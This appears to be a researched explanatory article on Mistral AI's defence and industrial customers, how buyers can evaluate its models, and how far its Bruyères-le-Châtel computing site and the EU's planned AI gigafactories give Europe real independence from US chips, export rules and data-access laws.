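Mensch told AFP that Mistral's agents can combine large amounts of data from different sources in a military headquarters and help with tactical coordination on the battlefield. Smaller models could also go into drones and other weapons, which are often more effective if they can act on their own. The military uses Airbus listed, cyber investigations and a coding assistant, are more modest.

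Mensch says the customer decides how to use the technology. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP. He argued that a defense ministry has much more legitimacy to make such decisions than a supplier, and that soldiers know their work and its dangers. He called those who disagree "ideologues", but accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers.

There is also a commercial reason for this policy. Governments that buy from Mistral to avoid depending on a foreign supplier would be reluctant to give a French company a veto over their operations.

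Other developers and their employees have taken a different view. Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon, though tensions have since eased somewhat. Google DeepMind staff protested against the sale of the company's technology to Israeli and American forces.

One argument for limits is that a developer often knows better than a ministry how its model fails. A commander may not realize, for instance, that a model becomes unreliable when its input images differ from its training data. A contract can also forbid a use before lawmakers have decided whether to allow it. Mensch's argument from legitimacy depends on how well the government concerned is overseen, because a ministry that answers to an independent parliament and courts has a better claim to decide alone than one that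 does not.

Mistral's choice of customers matters more because it may have no control over its systems after selling them. Asked by AFP about AI escaping human control, Mensch said Mistral always deploys its systems where "we can unplug them". On an isolated military network, only the customer can unplug them, and Mistral may not know what the model is doing. Its open-weight models are even harder to control. An official judging the policy should ask which governments Mistral would refuse and who at the company decides.

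### How a buyer can tell whether it works

A manufacturer can test a product like this in three ways, and should agree on the measures before it signs.

The first is accuracy on designs the model has not seen. The manufacturer should hold back a complete recent design, such as its newest car, and have the model predict the results before Mistral's engineers see them. It should check the largest errors as well as the average and, for crash predictions, the errors at the points closest to the occupants. A random sample from the archive is too easy a test because it will contain many near-copies of the training designs.

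It should also count the engineering hours saved, which differ from computing hours because an engineer can do other work while a 30-hour crash simulation runs. Suppose a team evaluates 400 designs a year and the new tools cut the engineer's work on each from five hours to two. That saves 1,200 hours, but if preparing data and checking the model's answers takes 700 hours, the net saving is 500.

The last measure is how many engineers still use the models every day a year later, without help from Mistral's staff. Airbus and BMW already have large AI programs, and The Next Web asks whether Mistral's tools will replace parts of these or only run alongside them as pilots. A renewal that a department pays for from its own budget is better evidence of lasting use than a successful demonstration.

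In its July account of the project, BMW explained what the model should do but gave no figures for accuracy, hours saved or number of users. The best measurements since the May announcements are those Cenzato and colleagues published in November. They show that BMW's engineers could train Emmi's network themselves on BMW's kind of problem, using a published method and a few hundred simulations, and get errors below 1 percent on familiar shapes. Mistral will therefore have to offer its industrial customers more than the network.

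## Checking the claim of European independence

Mistral describes its models and data centers as "sovereign" AI, a term for AI whose data, models and computing a country or customer controls. When it announced its September share sale, Mistral listed four things that a customer should keep under its control:

- data, which stays inside the customer's organization;
- models, which the customer can adapt;
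- computing, which is private and predictable;
- working systems, which the customer can audit.

Customers can also have Mistral run their requests inside the EU on machines it manages itself, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). That puts both the operator and the machines under European law.

Mistral's definition is more about the customer's control than Europe's independence. *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, told a conference in June, "It's not really about not being American." Lacroix acknowledged that Europe has no equivalent to American AI chips.

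*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, sets a higher standard for a planned group of very large computing sites. It defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep autonomous control of the site. A data center full of Nvidia chips can meet Mistral's definition without meeting this one.

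### The case for owning the machines

A supplier can withdraw an online service overnight. According to *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, European banks, hospitals and government departments lost their best tools for 18 days when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June. A bank running a Mistral model on its own computers, or on Mistral's in France, could have kept using it.

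If Nvidia refused to sell Mistral more GPUs, the ones at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working. La Clé Publique argues that sovereignty means having enough capacity and alternatives to choose, and that a country doesn't have to make every transistor itself. By that standard, a company that imports its chips is much better off than one that also rents nearly all its computing from foreign cloud providers. BTW Media makes a similar argument about the EU's planned sites, but warns that the word "sovereign" can hide how much those sites depend on a few suppliers.

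The case is therefore strongest for a sudden, short interruption like the one in June, and weaker for a dispute that lasts several years.

### What could fail at Bruyères-le-Châtel

The table applies the same test to each part of the project. The times are estimates, because Mistral's contracts are private.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | How quickly | What would still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Nvidia, the US government, or a stoppage at TSMC in Taiwan | At once for new orders | Installed GPUs, for years |
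| Networking and storage | Nvidia, the American company VAST Data, or the US government | At once for parts and support | Existing equipment, while spare parts last |
| Software | Nvidia, which controls CUDA and its drivers | At once for updates | Installed versions |
| Building | Eclairion, under the lease | Probably months | Nothing on this site |
| Electricity | Enedis, RTE or the French government | Minutes | Whatever backup power can support |
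| Loan | The seven banks, after a default | Weeks or months | The GPUs, perhaps under another operator |
| Shareholders | Investors who refuse to put in more money | At the next share sale | Everything, until cash runs out |
| Customers | Nvidia and any others at the site | Usually when contracts end | The machines, with less income |
| Model weights | Nobody, once a customer has a copy | Not applicable | The model, on any suitable machine |

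French organizations control the building and the electricity, the two layers that could shut down the whole site. American companies mainly control the supply of new equipment, spare parts and updates, so a break with them would damage the site slowly.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how slowly Mistral's supply of working GPUs would shrink without replacements. Meta traced about half of its 419 interruptions to GPUs or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its GPUs a year. At that rate, Mistral's 13,800 GPUs would fall to about 10,400 after three years. The real loss would probably be smaller because a restart or repair fixes many faults, although a broken switch or cooling pump can stop several GPUs at once.

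An embargo would do more harm to Mistral's plans, because its first three sites account for less than a tenth of the 1,000 MW it wants by 2030, and it still has to buy the chips for the rest. Lacroix told the June conference that it was a bit early for Mistral to think about designing its own chips, but that it would probably use a European one if someone made a good one.

Europe has some leverage in return, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with machines from ASML. But withholding those machines would take a long time to affect Nvidia and would hurt chip buyers everywhere, including in Europe. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate.

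The loan also ties Mistral to the United States, because about $720 million of it is in dollars and banks usually settle dollar payments there. None of the seven lenders is American, but if the US government imposed sanctions on Mistral, even the French banks would probably obey them. BNP Paribas, one of the seven, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions. Sanctions on a French AI company would be an extreme step, but a careful borrower could ask for the right to repay in euros.

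Mistral's shareholders include the American firms a16z, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, BlackRock and Nvidia. They cannot take back money they have already invested, and French law lets the government block a non-European takeover of a sensitive technology company. But Mistral has not published how voting rights are split between its European and other investors. EuroHPC JU would need this information because its test of European control considers shares, vetoes, board seats and commercial ties, and adds up the influence of multiple non-EU owners.

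### How US export rules reach France

US export rules cover advanced American chips even after they leave the country. They can also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they could apply to a Mistral chip made by TSMC or Samsung. Under restrictions introduced in 2022 and tightened in 2023, sellers need a license to supply the best AI chips to China and certain other countries, but generally not to France.

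U.S. rules on chip exports could change quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It exempted France and nine other EU members from the main limits, but not the other 17. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply. A project that needs new chips every year therefore depends on U.S. government decisions, even if France is on good terms with the United States today.

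The rules also affect lenders. If Mistral defaulted, the banks could not ship its GPUs to a Chinese buyer without an American license. That removes some bidders and could lower the resale price. Clifford Chance advises lenders to check export controls and foreign investment rules alongside customer contracts, because a project that fails its customers' sovereignty requirements can lose revenue or public funding.

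Mistral also has to be careful about who uses its machines. The US government put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The blacklist restricts what others can supply to the company, but it does not stop anyone from running a model that Z.ai has already published, so Mistral can host GLM-5.2. Selling Nvidia hardware to Z.ai, however, would fall under those restrictions.

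Washington could go further and put Mistral itself on the list. Nvidia would then have to stop sending it chips, parts and updates. The installed GPUs would probably keep running, since Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no remote "kill switch". An operator can test this by disconnecting part of the cluster from the internet and checking whether it still works.

### When American authorities can demand data

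Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities can order a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in Europe. Whether the law applies does not depend on the nationality of the chips. The authorities need a warrant or another legal order, which the company can challenge in court.

How far this reaches at Bruyères-le-Châtel depends on who provides the service:

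- A customer that runs Mistral's weights on its own computers need not send Mistral any data. American authorities would have to go through the customer or another supplier with access.
- A customer that buys directly from Mistral gives its data to a French company. Nvidia sold the GPUs, but that does not give it the data. Mistral has an office in California, however, so an American court might claim authority over the company. EU data protection law restricts compliance with foreign orders that are not based on an international agreement, and Mistral could be caught between the two.
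- A customer that reaches Mistral's machines through Microsoft's Azure uses an American provider. If Microsoft can access the data, it may have to hand it over, even though the machines are in France and belong to Mistral.

Microsoft has acknowledged this limit. Anton Carniaux, its head of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

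Encryption protects stored files if only the customer has the key, but a model normally has to process requests unencrypted. Remote maintenance can also create copies outside Mistral's control, for example if a supplier collects error logs that contain parts of requests. A buyer should ask who can log in to the machines and where the logs go. EuroHPC JU requires its planned sites to keep even this technical data inside the EU.

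### The dispute over Mistral's new business

Mistral began as a model developer and now also sells computing. Mensch got the idea from business customers who wanted a European alternative to the American cloud companies, according to PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership*. President Emmanuel Macron called the plan a "game changer". Critics object to Mistral's reliance on American companies and doubt that it can compete with the best models.

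Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat*, writes that the June cutoff made Mistral's offer more appealing, but that the company still trails the leading developers and uses American technology to catch up. Mistral promises customers that they will never be locked into one vendor's roadmap, prices or availability, but it is largely locked into Nvidia's. Because installed chips keep working, Mistral need not fear a sudden shutdown, but it is still exposed to Nvidia's prices.

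Another objection is that American companies will take the new European capacity. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to use Mistral's future GPUs. A French hospital can't use a GPU that Microsoft has rented, whoever owns it. Mistral replies that large customers make the expansion possible, which is reasonable if the machines would not exist without Microsoft's money. Mistral also keeps the machines when the contract ends. An official who helps fund such a site could ask that a share of the GPUs be available to European public services in an emergency.

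The most basic criticism is that Europe should not try to build the best models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen leans toward using AI rather than developing leading models. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European lab is unrealistic and wants Europe to build applications on models it buys. Jim Hagemann Snabe, an AI adviser to the Commission, has urged Europe to focus on productivity.

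Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". He argues that Europe made this mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget. He thinks AI could be worse because nobody owns the open standards the internet runs on, while the owner of a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Mensch has warned Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up, and that DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, agrees that Europe needs its own models.

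One Mistral customer's switch to Chinese models complicates this argument. The customer ran Qwen, GLM and Kimi on European servers instead of using Mistral's models and halved its costs, 虎嗅网 reports. Mistral now offers a Chinese model too, and ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) notes the oddity of including one in a plan for European sovereignty.

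A Chinese open-weight model on a European server is as safe from being cut off as a French one, since nobody can remove a copy that a customer has already downloaded. But a foreign developer can change the license of its next model or stop publishing models, and a European company that has never trained a large model could not quickly take over. Checking a foreign model for hidden behavior is also difficult. These are good reasons to keep some European ability to train models, but they don't show that every European customer should pay more for Mistral's models.

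Many jobs, such as sorting invoices or translating manuals, do not need the strongest model. They mostly need one that is good enough, affordable and reliably available. Airbus and BMW's physics models are small enough to train on a few machines. Difficult programming and defense against cyberattacks need a stronger model, because the best closed models are far ahead of Mistral Large 4 and an attacker may be using one. A sensible buyer might use the best available model for such work and keep an open-weight one ready in case it loses access to the first.

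### Public money, procurement and electricity

Bpifrance's roles as lender, shareholder and partner in the Fouju campus show that the French state is committed to Mistral, but the state could lose money in all three at once. Luxembourg's government also bought shares in September.

In June, the French government announced €655 million of investment in AI, a modest sum compared with the technology's cost and less than Mistral's March loan of €722 million. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls the investment paltry beside American spending and possibly too late.

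Mensch wants governments to help in other ways, including "buy European" rules that would favor European suppliers in public contracts. Such rules would help Mistral if they were based on the supplier's headquarters, but if they also required European chips, they would exclude Mistral and almost every other AI provider. The EU has also agreed in a World Trade Organization treaty to open many public contracts to American companies, with exceptions for security.

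Mensch also wants France to reserve electricity for European AI companies. *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that he raised the issue at a G7 lunch on 17 June, in front of Macron, von der Leyen and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that France could waste its advantage in cheap power by letting American companies use the electricity.

Even if Mistral's computers drew 1,000 MW, they and their cooling would use about 10.9 terawatt-hours a year at the cooling ratio planned for Fouju, or 12 percent of the electricity France exported in 2024. A reservation would therefore matter mostly as priority for grid connections. The government would also have to decide whether a French data center that serves Microsoft counts as European use.

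### The AI gigafactories in December 2026

The EU's largest project in this area is a plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories". Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites to be operating by mid-2028.

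EuroHPC JU measures the sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

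The first phase includes €1 billion of EU money. Up to €4 billion more depends on the next EU budget, and member states must at least match the EU's contributions. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. None of this money pays for construction directly, so private companies have to raise that money themselves, much as Mistral did.

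The EU has already moved an earlier AI gigafactory deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November, EuroHPC JU gave the medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budgets. The deadline for large sites has now passed, but there is no public list of bidders.

Mistral's 13,800 GB300s equal roughly 35,000 H100s by peak 16-bit speed, more than a medium gigafactory needs in its first phase. EuroHPC JU uses its own benchmark, so the official figure could differ. France's gigafactory bid, AION, is led by the cloud company Scaleway and aims for the equivalent of 288,000 H100s. Lockwood does not list Mistral among AION's notable members. France plans to contribute €100 million to the gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour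 créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That would equal the EU's first payment for a medium site, or half its first payment for a large one.

The sites will also have the same weaknesses as Bruyères-le-Châtel. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, to help the bidders get chips. BTW Media points out that such letters are not orders and set no price or delivery date. Bidders are expected to have European software working within four years of a site's opening, but EuroHPC JU only encourages them to use European chips.

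Large American cloud companies can be major customers of the gigafactories, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty rules. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the EU could end up relying on the same companies whose power it wants to reduce. The EU does require screening of users and a plan to bring in more European customers over time. Whether these measures are enough will depend on how much capacity the first contracts leave for European customers.
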